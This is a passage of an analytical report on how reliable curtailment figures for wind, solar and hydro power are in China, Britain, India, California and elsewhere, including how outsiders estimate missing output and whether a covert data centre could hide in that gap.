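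The record is weakest for small stations. Monthly output statistics such as the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Energy Production in March 2026* (2026) leave out firms with annual revenue below 20 million yuan. A hydro station selling power at 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour would need to sell 67 GWh a year to reach that threshold. *2023年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2024), the government's annual review of renewable power, reports that 371 GW of ordinary dams generated 1,280 TWh in 2023, a capacity factor of 39%. At that price and capacity factor, the monthly statistics leave out a firm whose only station is smaller than about 19 MW.

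Most of the 5,131 small stations on Sichuan's 2021 rectification list are probably below that size, though a firm that owns several might pass the threshold. Annual statistics cover more of these stations, but a 10 MW station that sold its surplus to a neighbour over a private wire could still be missing from both the monthly output series and the spill figures. The hydro stations that supplied bitcoin miners were in roughly this position, and officials had to find them by inspection.

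### Who gains from a low figure

Chinese governments began setting curtailment targets in the 2010s. A 2017 national plan to reduce hydro, wind and solar curtailment called for a system of supervision and assessment. The action plan that followed, *清洁能源消纳行动计划（2018-2020 年）*, required national curtailment in 2018 to be below 12% for wind and 5% for solar. The wind limit was slightly below the 12.2% implied by figures for the first nine months of 2017.

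The target that lasted was a utilisation rate of 95%, or 5% curtailment. Officials set it to protect existing investors' returns, according to China Policy's *renewable energy utilisation target relaxed*, but it also restricted new construction. Each new solar farm in a congested province lowers the rate, so a province near the limit had to stop approving projects, add power lines and storage, or find a way to report less curtailment.

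The limit moved in 2024. The State Council's plan for saving energy and a notice from the energy regulator on 4 June both allowed utilisation to fall to 90%. Experts told Wang that this would make room for more wind and solar. A simple case shows how much room. Take a province whose plants could generate 100 TWh a year and lose 5 TWh of it, and suppose that it has to curtail half of what any new plant could produce. New plants with a potential output of *x* bring the province to the 10% limit when:

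(5 + 0.5*x*) ÷ (100 + *x*) = 0.10

The solution is 12.5 TWh, so the province could expand its fleet by an eighth, which the old limit would not have allowed. It would waste 6.25 TWh of the extra output.

Afterwards, reported solar and wind curtailment rates both more than doubled between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. Much of this rise is real. Myllyvirta calculates that the fleet's output per unit of capacity fell by 19% for solar and 10% for wind between 2022 and 2025, although the weather improved slightly, and a change in reporting habits could not have caused that. Officials may also have become more willing to report losses once the limit was looser.

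Since April 2024, a grid company that fails to buy the renewable output it is obliged to buy has had to compensate the plant's owner for the lost sales. If it refuses to correct the failure, the regulator can fine it up to the amount of the loss. The same company reports the curtailment and assigns its cause, so it has its own motive to attribute curtailment to market trading or the plant's equipment, because it is then less likely to have to pay compensation.

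Plant owners have the opposite motive, because a higher loss figure supports a claim for compensation. Their monitoring systems record wind speed and the output of every turbine, so owners can often tell when the grid company has understated a loss. Myllyvirta notes that people in the industry have long said actual curtailment is much higher than the official statistics. Their complaints are partisan, but they have better data than any outside analyst.

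Provinces also have quotas for the renewable share of the electricity they use. The review for 2023 reports that 25 of them met the quota and that the national share was 32.0%. It attributes the shortfalls in Hunan, Chongqing, Guangdong and Guangxi to low river flows. *2019年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2020) ranks provinces by the same measure, with Tibet highest at 88.7%. A declared data centre that ran on surplus wind would help its province meet the quota, so local officials who kept one secret would lose credit towards a target they are judged on.

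### What the government has published since 2013

Outsiders have had more or less detail at different times:

| Published | Period covered | Detail given |
|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 2012 | Wind only, with rough curtailment rates for the worst areas |
| Late 2017 | January–September 2017 | Wind by province, with generation, running hours, curtailed volume and rate |
| From 2021 | Monthly | Utilisation rates by province |
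| July 2026 | January–June 2026 | National rates of 8.6% for solar and 9.1% for wind |

The Japan Electric Power Information Center's *中国：2012年風力運転状況* (2013) reports that China's regulator announced that more than half of the wind power in Jilin and eastern Inner Mongolia had been curtailed during the heating season. The regulator put curtailment at 20% in western Inner Mongolia and parts of Gansu and Hebei, and at more than 10% in Heilongjiang and Liaoning. Wind farms averaged the equivalent of 1,890 hours at full output in 2012, 30 fewer than in 2011.

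The 2017 table was the most useful for analysts because it gave volumes next to rates, so they could check one against the other. But it has no curtailment figure for 20 of the 31 provinces, including Shandong, which had about 10 GW of wind farms at the time. The blanks may stand for zero, amounts below a rounding threshold, or missing data. According to a footnote, Xinjiang's figure includes the Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs its own towns and farms there.

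Monthly provincial figures followed under a 2021 notice on wind and solar development, whose stated aim was to guide rational investment. *PV 91.2%! National New Energy Grid Connection and Consumption in March 2026* (2026), from the trade information service Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), cites that notice as the basis for the figures.

SMM's notice also makes it less clear when the monthly figures ended. Howe and Varadhan gave the date as March 2026, but SMM announced the provincial figures for March on 9 May. If the regulator had released nothing after March, SMM would have needed another source for those figures, which is possible because it also draws on market contacts.

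A simpler reading is that March was the last month covered and its figures came out in the spring as usual, so the missing months begin with April. Grid companies' March forms were due on 10 April, which makes publication in early May plausible. Myllyvirta's June analysis also used first-quarter curtailment data from the national monitoring centre, which compiles the official rates. By August, when Howe and Varadhan wrote, the April and May figures would have been overdue. The regulator did not answer their request for comment.

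The 91.2% in SMM's headline is presumably national solar utilisation, which would put solar curtailment in March at 8.8%. That is close to the 8.6% that the regulator later gave for the half-year, so there is no sign that it changed its method when it stopped publishing provincial figures. Its reason for stopping is unknown. The rates were rising towards the 10% limit and had become embarrassing, but the regulator might also have withdrawn the series to revise it.

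### Narrow definition, gaps or falsification

The evidence for a narrow definition is the strongest, because much of it is in the rules themselves. They explicitly exclude faults and rooftop curtailment and, by Myllyvirta's account of "system reasons", also the market, connection and special categories. These exclusions would lower the official rate even if all the reported data were accurate. Because they are permanent, an analyst can allow for them if their size stays roughly constant. The move to market sales makes that less safe, because it shifts losses out of the official count even when the plants and the weather stay the same.

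Some evidence suggests that the reported total misses losses that fit the definition. The blanks in the 2017 table and the treatment of small dams show that coverage has been uneven. Myllyvirta found that the rise in reported curtailment explains only a quarter of the fall in output per unit of capacity between 2022 and 2025, and he attributes the rest to the exclusions or to gaps in reporting. His data can't separate the two, because both kinds of loss are missing from the reported total.

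There is no direct evidence that anyone has falsified the figures, but there is a motive to do so and there are no independent checks. The statistics law forbids companies from supplying false data, and regulators can inspect the records of grid companies and power plants and order corrections. Inner Mongolia's 2017 rules for controlling solar plants penalise a station 1% of the electricity it delivers that month each time it reports untruthfully on how it carried out a grid order. For a 100 MW station with a capacity factor of 18%, that is about 130 MWh, worth about 39,000 yuan at 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. The rule covers reports on grid orders, so a poor estimate of lost output would not break it.

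Some published figures are evidence against wholesale falsification. A government determined to hide curtailment would be unlikely to have announced a rate above 50% for two regions in 2013, or 33% for Gansu in 2017. China Policy cites published 2023 utilisation rates of 78% for solar in Tibet, 91.4% for solar in Qinghai, 94.2% for wind in Qinghai and 93.2% for wind in western Inner Mongolia, all below the 95% target then in force. These figures don't rule out smaller adjustments or altered data from individual plants.

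A government hiding a data centre might not need to falsify the total. If a hidden site used power that a plant would otherwise have lost, the plant's losses would fall. The grid company could then keep the official rate unchanged by moving an equal amount from the market category, which is not published, into system reasons. The losses on the form would all be real, but some would be in the wrong category. To detect this, a verifier would need the plant's records of which orders it received and why.

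Provincial figures would allow a simple test for a more ordinary kind of shading, in which officials adjust their numbers to meet the limit. If this were happening, results should bunch just on the right side of the limit, with many provinces at 90% or 91% utilisation and unusually few at 89%. The test needs many observations. Monthly wind and solar rates for 31 provinces would provide up to 744 a year, while the national half-year statement provides two.

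## How reliable curtailment figures are in other countries

China's grid companies estimate how much output is lost to curtailment, and the public now sees little more than a national percentage. Some other grids publish half-hourly data for individual wind farms, which outsiders have used to find large errors. Nobody outside China's government could run the same tests on China's figures.

### California's forecasts

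The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs the grid for most of the state, sorts curtailment by cause. For its monthly figures, CAISO (2026) starts from a plant's "dispatch upper limit", the most the operator could ask it to produce at that moment given its outages, its bids and how fast it can change output. It then subtracts the output scheduled for the plant in the real-time market. If the plant offered a fixed quantity instead of a price, the calculation starts from that quantity.

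The daily reports use a simpler method. CAISO's *Wind and Solar Curtailment May 26, 2025* (2025) defines curtailment as the forecast minus actual production, whenever production falls short. Both methods depend on the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose CAISO expects 100 MW from a solar farm and orders it down to 60 MW. The record will show 40 MW of curtailment. If clouds would have limited the farm to 85 MW anyway, the real loss, which no meter can measure, was 25 MW.

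The daily reports list curtailed energy by hour, by source (wind or solar) and by cause (local congestion or system-wide oversupply). The hourly entries for 26 May 2025 add up to about 34 GWh. Curtailment peaked at 4.7 GWh in an hour around midday, but was 62 MWh in the fifth hour of the day and too small to list in the sixth. A 100 MW data centre would have used about 2% of the surplus at midday, but before dawn it would have needed more energy than was curtailed.

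California's figures also show how much a curtailment total depends on whether it includes losses from market bidding. From January to 26 May 2025, CAISO recorded 2.71 TWh of curtailment, 80% of it caused by local congestion. Nearly all of the curtailment happened because the market rejected a plant's price bid. If CAISO left out these losses, its total would fall to 1,208 MWh, less than 0.05% of what it reports. China's official figure leaves out some losses from market trading but still counts congestion, so the effect there must be far smaller, though outsiders cannot say how much smaller.

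CAISO's reports do not name plants, so a verifier could see when the surplus occurred but not which plants it came from. The reports also leave out rooftop panels, which do not bid into the market. CAISO marks the daily numbers as preliminary and tells readers not to base any conclusion on them.

### Britain's wind farms and their declarations

In Britain, wind farms estimate their own lost output, and the estimate determines how much they earn. An hour before each half-hour of trading, every large generating unit sends the National Energy System Operator (NESO) a "final physical notification", its best estimate of what it will produce. Most of the trouble starts in Scotland, which has a lot of wind farms and too few lines to England. When the lines fill up, NESO pays farms to cut their output:

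payment = (declared output − output NESO asks for) × price the farm bid

A wind farm that could produce only 80 MW might declare 100 MW. If NESO pays it £70 per megawatt-hour to stop for an hour, the farm receives £7,000 instead of £5,600. Because the turbines are stopped, no one can check the declaration against metered output.

The evidence that wind farms overstated their output comes from two groups of outsiders. Intini and Waterson (2023), in *Strategic behaviour by wind generators*, studied Scottish wind farms over 509 days in 2018 and 2019. These farms lost a subsidy worth just under £50 for each megawatt-hour they did not generate, but NESO's predecessor paid them almost £70 on average to stop. Intini and Waterson used demand, forecast wind and breakdowns of an undersea cable to England to estimate how likely curtailment was at any time. They compared declared output with actual output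 and found that the farms overstated more when curtailment was more likely.

Bad forecasting alone is hard to accept as the explanation for that pattern, because a broken cable does not make the wind harder to predict. However, strong wind also makes curtailment more likely, and it may increase forecasting errors.

Bloomberg used 30 million market records from 2018 to June 2023 to compare wind farms' forecasts with their output when they were not curtailed. Energy Voice reports that 40 of the 121 farms overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%. If they overstated as much when NESO's predecessor was paying them to stop generating, consumers overpaid by about £51 million.

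At £70 a megawatt-hour, £51 million pays for about 0.7 TWh of curtailment that never happened, or a steady 15 MW over five and a half years. That hardly matters in a national total, but it matters a lot for a single farm. According to Energy Voice, Dorenell, a Scottish wind farm, overstated its forecasts by around 26%, so a verifier who accepted its declarations would have credited it with more surplus than it had.

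The energy regulator, Ofgem, opened an inquiry on the day the government responded to Bloomberg's story, but the payments that followed were for charging too high a price to reduce output. Dorenell agreed to pay £5.53 million, which Ofgem's *Compliance of Dorenell Windfarm Limited with the TCLC* describes as 10% of its expected turnover for 2023 and probably the legal maximum. Beatrice, an offshore farm with 84 turbines, admitted the same breach and paid £33.14 million, according to Ofgem. Beatrice had also overstated its forecasts by 6–10% between September 2021 and July 2022, according to Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules*, but the payment was not for that. Ofgem's investigation into the Moray East wind farm is also about prices.

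To address the overstated volumes, NESO itself began monitoring wind farms against accuracy thresholds in March 2025. A draft revision, NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026), would extend the thresholds to every kind of generator. Over a month, a wind unit's declarations should differ from its metered output by no more than 3% of its available capacity, after overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The mean error fell from 6.95% in 2023 to 5.03% in 2024 and 3.36% in 2025. NESO publishes each unit's errors monthly and can report a unit to Ofgem after six months of missed thresholds.

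The threshold is looser than it looks because it is a share of capacity. A 100 MW farm that produces 30 MW on average can declare 33 MW and still pass, although it has overstated its output by 10%. That would have put it on Bloomberg's list if Bloomberg measured against output. In a strong wind, when most curtailment happens, the same 3 MW would be a much smaller share of output. The draft test also skips every half-hour in which NESO told the unit to change its output, because the meter reading then can't show whether the declaration was accurate. The farm is therefore tested only when overstating earned it nothing. This would still catch a farm that routinely overstates its output, but probably not one that can predict when NESO will curtail it.

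The temptation has grown as wind constraint costs have risen. *Cost of switching off wind farms passes £1.5bn, topping 2025 total* (Young, 2026) cites a calculation by the supplier Octopus Energy that these costs had reached £1.51 billion by early October 2026, including a record £404.3 million in September.

Small plants are the main gap in Britain's data. Intini and Waterson note that most early and small projects connect to local networks, where the system operator cannot see them. NESO has proposed lowering the size at which plants must take part in its balancing market, according to Cornwall Insight's *Comment on NESO's Reformed National Pricing proposal* (2026). A farm that chooses not to run when prices are negative is also not recorded as curtailed, because it declares zero output.

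### India's competing totals

India's national dispatch centre, run by the state-owned Grid Controller of India, has reported curtailment only since late May 2025. Kumar's *India Lost 2.3 TWh of Solar Generation Due to Curtailment* gives the total for the rest of that year, as calculated by the energy think tank Ember. A verifier therefore has no normal year to compare with.

Analysts' estimates of India's curtailment also differ for the same months. For January to March 2026, S&P Global (2026) reports 184 GWh from the dispatch centre's data, or 0.27% of wind and solar output. Dey (2026), in *India’s Solar Generation Rose 24 Percent YoY in Q4 FY26*, reports CREA's count of about 199 GWh. Ember's total is 470 GWh, and its *Transmission gaps are beginning to constrain India's rapid renewables integration* (2026) attributes 300 GWh to transmission constraints alone, more than either of the other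 totals for all causes.

The gap is wider for April. World Game Workshop's *Renewable energy curtailment critical issue; India requires super grid like China* (2026) repeats an Indian Express report that the grid curtailed an average of 23 GWh of solar power a day that month. Energetica India's *India Curtails 8,133 GWh of Solar Power in April-June Amid Grid Constraints* (2026) reports that in July the renewable energy minister gave Parliament an April figure that works out to 81 GWh a day.

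| Period | Count | Curtailed energy (GWh) |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026, wind and solar | S&P Global | 184 |
| January–March 2026, wind and solar | CREA | about 199 |
| January–March 2026, wind and solar | Ember | 470 |
| April 2026, solar | Indian Express | about 690 |
| April 2026, solar | Minister | 2,417 |

The minister's figure covers "curtailment and restrictions", and the restrictions may explain the difference. Many new Indian plants have started up before their permanent power lines were ready. The ratings agency ICRA estimated that about a third of 54.8 GW of recently commissioned capacity, or 18 GW, was using temporary grid access in May 2026 (cited in pv magazine, 2026). Grid operators cut these plants' output most heavily in the sunny hours. Ember notes that the plants receive no compensation, so a count based on compensated curtailment orders could easily miss these cuts.

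A rough calculation suggests that this could account for the April gap. If all 18 GW were solar with a capacity factor of 25%, it could have generated about 3,300 GWh that month. The two April counts differ by 1,730 GWh, so to explain the gap these plants would have had to lose about half their output. That is a large share, but plants with the lowest priority for transmission might well lose that much. The government has not published the breakdown needed to check this.

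The minister's total for April to June, 8,133 GWh, is 17 times Ember's for the previous quarter. Stronger sun explains little of that increase. Solar output rose by about a fifth, from 48.9 TWh to roughly 58 TWh, and according to S&P Global heatwaves pushed electricity use 13.2% above the year before, which should have allowed the grid to use more solar power. Some of the jump probably comes from a change in what was counted. The half-year total of 8.6 TWh therefore adds two figures that may not cover the same plants.

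Later monthly totals have a different flaw. The consultancy JMK Research put curtailment in September 2026 at 378.52 GWh, 43% less than in August. But Makhana Mornings' *India’s renewable power needs the right time and route to market* (2026) points out that JMK treats days without published data as days without curtailment. Three missing days would make a month's total about a tenth too low, which would look like an improvement. A covert data centre would also lower the total, so a verifier would first have to rule out missing data.

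JMK also reports 118.6 GW of curtailed capacity for the month, which is the sum of the daily figures. A plant that lost output on 20 days counts 20 times, so the total does not measure how much capacity was idle at any one moment.

Ember counts only projects connected to the interstate network, so it misses plants that serve a single state. None of these totals include the nearly four million household solar systems that Indians have installed under one subsidy scheme since February 2024.

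### Texas, Australia, Brazil, Germany and Japan

Texas and Australia publish records for individual plants. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, releases each generating unit's possible output, dispatch instructions and actual output after 60 days. Subtracting actual from possible output gives the curtailment, including any caused by low prices. As in Britain, however, the plant's owner supplies the possible output figure. Australia's market operator publishes five-minute availability and dispatch targets for large units about a day later. Its quarterly reports separate output that the network could not take from output that owners withdrew because prices were too low. Neither set of figures includes rooftop panels, a large omission in Australia, where they produce more than the big solar farms.

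Brazil's grid operator publishes half-hourly records for wind and solar plants, with a code for the cause of each restriction. Its detailed files include measured wind speed and sunlight, so an outsider could recalculate the estimate of lost output. Disputes are mostly about the codes. Owners can claim compensation for some losses caused by unavailable transmission lines but not for those caused by oversupply, and the wind and solar industry associations have taken the regulator to court over the rules. Because the codes help determine who pays for lost output, they are a poor guide to why a plant was restricted.

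German network operators must compensate owners when congestion forces a plant to cut its output, which gives both parties a reason to document the loss. The regulator publishes totals, and the transmission companies list their individual orders. Neither includes output lost when a wind farm stops because prices are negative, since no network operator ordered it to stop. In Japan, the regional network companies publish how much solar and wind output they curtailed, and a national coordinating body reviews whether they followed the rules. Their figures cover whole regions, so they would help little in checking a particular solar farm.

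### Ethiopia's dams and bitcoin miners

Surplus hydropower is harder to track in countries that do not publish how much water their dams spill. Dams produce 95% of the electricity generated by Ethiopian Electric Power, the state utility. *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals* (Yaregal, 2026) reports that the utility's capacity utilisation fell to 60% in the last fiscal year, against a target of 67%. But utilisation can fall because reservoirs are low, customers are few or turbines are broken. Only a lack of customers leaves a surplus, and a single yearly percentage does not show which cause was responsible.

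Bitcoin miners' electricity bills are more informative to an outsider. The utility began selling miners electricity for foreign currency to earn money from "stranded power", according to Mariblock's *Ethiopia halts new crypto mining permits as power capacity reaches limit*. Twenty-five firms were mining when it stopped issuing permits, and nearly twenty more were waiting. TheEnergyMag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025) puts the miners' payments at $220 million for the fiscal year that ended in mid-2025, at a price of $0.0314 per kilowatt-hour. Dividing the payments by the price gives 7 TWh, an average load of 800 MW.

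That estimate is better than most countries' spill figures would allow, but it does not fit well with the utility's other numbers. The company expected miners to take a third of national supply in the following year. A 60% utilisation rate on a fleet that grew to 9,730 MW implies output of about 46 TWh. A third of that would be 15 TWh, twice what the miners had just bought. Either their use was about to double or "utilisation" means something other than actual output divided by possible output.

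Most of the miners built near the main transmission lines around Addis Ababa rather than beside the dams. They are ordinary grid customers, unlike the Chinese miners who bought directly from small hydro stations. The utility knows exactly how much electricity each one uses but does not publish those figures. A national revenue figure for "data mining" would not help a foreign analyst determine whether one of the buildings held AI chips.

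The surplus also proved less dependable than buyers had hoped. In August 2025 the utility's chief executive, Ashebir Balcha, said that it would sign no more mining contracts and intended to end existing ones. Awol (2025), in *Ethiopia flirts with a Kazakhstan moment as Bitcoin miners weigh exit*, describes price rises of about 30% in December 2025, 24% in July 2026 and 28% in July 2027, which together would roughly double the price. Miners warned that 90% of operations could close. In August 2026 miners were still the utility's largest source of revenue, but the utility had cut their supply to around 23% of the contracted amount because less water was reaching the dams. At that rate, an 800 MW load would fall to about 190 MW in what is normally the wettest season.

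### Ranking the figures

The ranking below depends mainly on whether an outsider could check the estimate of lost output at a single plant, then on how often the data are published and how complete they are. The ranking includes China for comparison.

| Rank | Country | Finest public detail | Reason for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Britain | Large units, every half-hour | Outsiders have already measured the errors, and the operator now publishes them for each unit. Farms still declare their own possible output, and small plants are missing. |
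| 2 | Brazil | Plants, every half-hour, with cause | Weather measurements allow an independent estimate. The stated causes affect compensation and are in dispute. |
| 3 | Australia | Large units, every five minutes | Price-driven and network losses appear separately. Rooftop solar is missing. |
| 4 | Texas | Units, after 60 days | The data cover losses of every cause, but possible output comes from the owners and the delay is long. |
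| 5 | California | Whole grid, hourly, by cause | The causes and timing are clear, but no plant can be checked. |
| 6 | Germany | Individual orders from transmission companies | Compensation leaves a paper trail. Plants that stop because of negative prices are missing. |
| 7 | Japan | Regional totals | A separate body reviews the cuts, but single plants are not shown. |
| 8 | India | National totals | Counts for the same month differ by a factor of 3.5, and the series is less than two years old. |
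| 9 | China | National percentages for the half-year | Volumes, excluded losses and current provincial rates are unpublished. |
| 10 | Ethiopia | Yearly utilisation of the whole fleet | Spilled water cannot be separated from drought or idle turbines. |

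## Estimating curtailment from outside

An analyst without access to grid records can estimate what a country's wind and solar plants could have generated in the weather they had, then subtract the generation reported in official statistics to find the missing output. Most of what outsiders know about curtailment in China comes from this calculation, including the estimate of 360 TWh for the first half of 2026.

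### From weather data to missing output

An invented province with 10 GW of wind farms shows the steps for one month of 720 hours:

1. The analyst lists the wind farms with their locations and capacities.
2. A weather archive supplies the wind speed at each farm for every hour. The average for the month is 6.6 metres a second.
3. The analyst takes several past years in which the grid curtailed little and works out how the province's capacity factor varied with wind speed. Suppose it was 26% in months that averaged 7 metres a second, and rose or fell by five percentage points for each metre a second.
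4. At 6.6 metres a second, the farms should have reached 24%. That is 10 GW × 720 hours × 0.24, or 1,728 GWh.
5. The official statistics give 1,368 GWh. The missing output is 360 GWh, or 21% of what the weather allowed.

The past years in step 3 have to be nearly free of curtailment. Otherwise the model's estimate of normal output will be too low, and it will underestimate curtailment.

Small errors grow in the final subtraction, as they do with the grid companies' sample turbines. If the wind really averaged 6.4 metres a second, the farms could have made only 1,656 GWh and the missing output was 288 GWh. A 3% error in the wind speed would have inflated the estimate of missing output by a quarter.

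Such errors are common because the archives come from reanalysis, in which meteorologists run a modern weather model over old observations. The model's grid squares are often 25 km or more across, too coarse to separate a ridge from the valley beside it. *Towards a global dynamic wind atlas* (2020) corrected two of these archives with a more detailed wind map before simulating wind power in several countries.

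The plant list is easier to obtain. Global Energy Monitor's public lists cover solar farms of 1 MW or more and wind farms of 10 MW or more, according to Yu and colleagues, but not rooftop panels. An analyst who distrusted declared capacities could check them against *Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), which mapped solar and wind installations from satellite images.

### The estimates for China

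Qin and Shearer followed these steps province by province. They took monthly capacity and running hours from the China Electricity Council, and hourly wind speed, sunlight, temperature and humidity at plant locations from two American weather archives. Temperature matters because a solar panel typically loses 0.4–0.5% of its output for each degree above 25 °C, according to *Effect of electrical operating conditions on thermal behavior of PV modules* by Osama, Tina and colleagues.

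Qin and Shearer fitted their model to 2020–2023, which gives at most 48 monthly observations for each technology in each province. Some output was curtailed in those years. Tibet's solar utilisation, for example, was 78% in 2023. An analyst can add reported losses back before fitting the model, but unreported losses lower the baseline and make later estimates of missing output too low.

Myllyvirta used the same approach for the website Carbon Brief in June 2026 to explain why output was lagging behind capacity. The rise in reported curtailment accounts for only a quarter of the fall in capacity factors from 2022 to 2025 (19% for solar and 10% for wind). Since the weather improved slightly, the other three-quarters must come from unreported curtailment or from something the model misses.

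The fall continued in the first quarter of 2026. Wind's capacity factor dropped from 27% to 22%, so 23% more capacity produced only 1% more electricity. Myllyvirta attributes about half of the drop to weather. The other half, about 2.5 percentage points, comes to about 35 TWh over three months for a 640 GW fleet. Solar's capacity factor fell by 11%, about a quarter of it because of weather.

January and February provide the strongest evidence of curtailment because capacity factors fell even though wind and sunshine were both better than a year earlier. An error in the weather data could explain this only if it were large enough to make worse conditions look better. Spring is harder to interpret because its winds were unusually weak.

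June was worse still. Qin and colleagues estimate that wind output was 19.7% lower than a year earlier because winds were unusually weak across the whole country, and CREA changed its wind model that month. Their June figures for wind and solar output are model estimates, which they may revise when official data arrive. For solar, they assume that curtailment stayed at its average for the previous three months, so an analyst who subtracted their solar figure from potential output would only get the assumed curtailment back.

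CREA's published estimates are also hard to reconcile. In May 2026, Myllyvirta and Qin calculated in *What drove China's historic drop in power-sector emissions?* that wind and solar plants would have generated 13% more in 2025 without curtailment and similar losses. In August, Qin and Shearer put curtailment in the first half of that year at 19.7%, which means the plants they covered could have generated 25% more.

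If output was similar in both halves of 2025, losses in the second half were only about 1–5% of output, depending on which plants the 13% covers. That is hard to believe, given losses of 19.7% and 26.1% in the half-years on either side. The official figures alone put curtailment for the whole of 2025 at 6% for wind and 5% for solar.

The two publications also differ on Ningxia. Myllyvirta and Qin single it out for relatively low curtailment in 2025, while Qin and Shearer place it among the provinces that lost 15–30% in the year to June 2026. Part of the difference may be real, since curtailment rose quickly in 2026. CREA's change of wind model may explain some of the rest. Neither publication gives an error range.

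Analysts have also lost the monthly provincial rates that let them separate reported from unreported losses. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, suggests that the regulator may be revising the indicator. If a revised indicator counted more kinds of loss, the official rate could jump without any change at the plants.

### Other explanations for low output

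**Rooftop solar** usually produces less per gigawatt than large farms, because roofs are often shaded or face the wrong way. As the share of rooftop solar grows, the average capacity factor falls even without curtailment. Suppose rooftops have a capacity factor of 12% and large farms 16%. If rooftops grew from 30% to 45% of capacity, the average would fall from 14.8% to 14.2%, a drop of only 4%. On these assumptions, the average would fall by the full 19% only if rooftops replaced every large solar farm in the country.

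The geography also counts against this explanation, because estimated losses are very low in Zhejiang and Jiangsu, which have a lot of rooftop solar. But Shandong and Hebei also have a lot of rooftop solar, and Myllyvirta and Qin list them among the provinces that lost the most energy in 2025, so rooftop solar may have inflated the estimates there.

**Poorer sites** seem a less likely explanation in China, even though developers tend to use the best land first. Most of the newest large plants there are in the north and north-west, which are sunnier or windier than most of the east. The model also uses weather at each plant's location, so it allows for some of the differences between sites.

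Crowding is more of a problem because turbines slow the wind for the farms behind them. *Long-range near-surface wake signatures of offshore wind farm clusters* (2023) reports long wakes in satellite radar images of the sea. A model fitted to data from 2020–2023 would not account for the wind that the newest farms in a megabase take from their neighbours, so it would count the lost output as curtailment.

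**The way statisticians count capacity** could matter more than either. A solar farm may have 130 MW of panels but only 100 MW of inverters, the devices that convert the panels' output for the grid. If it averages 20 MW, its capacity factor is 20% by the inverter rating and 15% by the panel rating. Switching from the inverter rating to the panel rating would look like a 23% fall, more than the whole decline in solar. Qin and Shearer take capacity and running hours from the same source, which helps only if that source has kept to one rating.

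Plants finished late in the period count towards capacity before they have had time to generate much. In 2025 developers hurried to connect solar farms before a new pricing policy took effect. Qin and colleagues' figures imply that developers added about 97 GW in May alone, to a fleet of about 985 GW. If statisticians divided that month's output by end-of-month capacity, the capacity factor came out about 5% too low.

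Over the whole of 2025, the same effect would be only about 1%. By May 2026 new solar installations had fallen to 8.7 GW a month, so the effect would have almost vanished. Late plants therefore cannot explain the low output of 2026. Some developers may also have declared unfinished farms complete to meet the deadline, and these would have appeared as missing output until the work was done.

**Ageing** is too slow to matter much. If panels lose half a percent of their output a year, three years of ageing would explain a fall of about 1.5% in a fleet with no new panels. The effect in China would be smaller, because about a quarter of its solar capacity at the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

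### Testing the method in Germany

No one has published a comparable test of the Chinese estimates, but *Do wind and solar curtail at negative electricity prices?* (Hirth, 2026) applied the same kind of calculation to Germany and measured its errors. To estimate how much wind and solar output owners withheld because prices were negative, Hirth estimated potential output for every hour, then subtracted actual output and the curtailment that grid operators had ordered.

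Hirth fitted his model only to hours in which no owner had a reason to stop generating, so that it would not treat curtailed output as normal. In those hours, the day-ahead price was at least €5 per megawatt-hour and the price for last-minute imbalances was not deeply negative. That left 139,384 hours for wind and 102,842 for solar, far more than the 48 months available for a Chinese province.

Hirth then checked how much output the model found missing when little or none should have been. The results give a rough idea of the errors:

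| Period tested | Wind output wrongly found missing, as a share of potential |
|---|---|
| Hours with prices above €5, 2022 to October 2026 | −1% |
| Hours with prices from €0 to €5, 2022 to October 2026 | 5% |
| Negative-price hours in each year from 2010 to 2014 | −11% to 4% |

A negative number means that the farms produced more than the model estimated they could. The first row makes the model look more accurate than it is, because most of those hours were also used to fit it. The second row may include a little real curtailment by owners who were watching later prices. The third row is the fairest test, because few owners had a reason to stop production in those years, but it covers only 12 to 64 hours a year.

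Solar curtailment was harder to estimate. When Hirth assumed that output rose in proportion to sunlight, the model showed curtailment in years when there should have been none. Correcting the estimate separately for 20 levels of sunlight removed most of this false result, but the final model still gave negative curtailment for 2023 and 2024, and Hirth makes no claim about solar curtailment before 2025. The model's bias also varied half as much from year to year with one series of capacity data as with another.

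These errors are too small to explain the gap between the Chinese estimates, but they are large compared with a data centre's electricity use. China's wind and solar fleet could have generated about 1,610 TWh in the first half of 2026. An error of 1% would be 16 TWh, nearly four times what a 1 GW data centre uses in six months, and an error of 5% would be 80 TWh. The official figure and the outside estimate differ by about 240 TWh, or 15% of potential output, which is more than the error in Hirth's worst test year. The Chinese model is based on much less data, so its errors could be larger, but it would have to be very wrong for the official figure to be right.

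Hirth also found that German statistics left out about a quarter of the electricity curtailed at wind farms in 2025. They recorded the 6.6 TWh lost to grid operators' orders but not the 2.1 TWh or so lost to negative prices. If CREA's estimate is right, China's official statistics leave out about two-thirds of its curtailment.

One of Hirth's sources of error would be especially serious in a country that wanted to conceal information about its electricity. Germany's hourly output figures are estimates that grid companies extrapolate from a sample of plants. If those figures were too low in negative-price hours, the shortfall would look exactly like curtailment, and none of his tests would detect the error.

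### Electricity used off the books

A secret data centre would have the same effect, because the calculation combines three quantities that outsiders cannot separate:

missing output = curtailed output + output used off the books + error in the estimate

Suppose a province's plants could have made 100 TWh and the statistics record 78 TWh. The missing output is 22 TWh whether the grid curtailed all of it or a covert data centre used 1 TWh of it over a private line. Better weather data would not distinguish these cases, because the plants could have made 100 TWh in both.

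Legitimate factories may already be doing something similar. Yu and colleagues report that more than 10 GW of Chinese wind and solar capacity is dedicated to making hydrogen, producing at least 250,000 tonnes a year. At 55–60 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, that takes 14–15 TWh of electricity a year, as much as a data centre drawing a constant 1.6 or 1.7 GW. If the generation statistics omit some of these wind and solar plants, their electricity appears as missing output.

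That load is likely to grow. Another 53 GW of wind and solar capacity for hydrogen is in development, enough to make 1.6 million tonnes a year. At the same rate, making that much hydrogen would use about 90 TWh a year.

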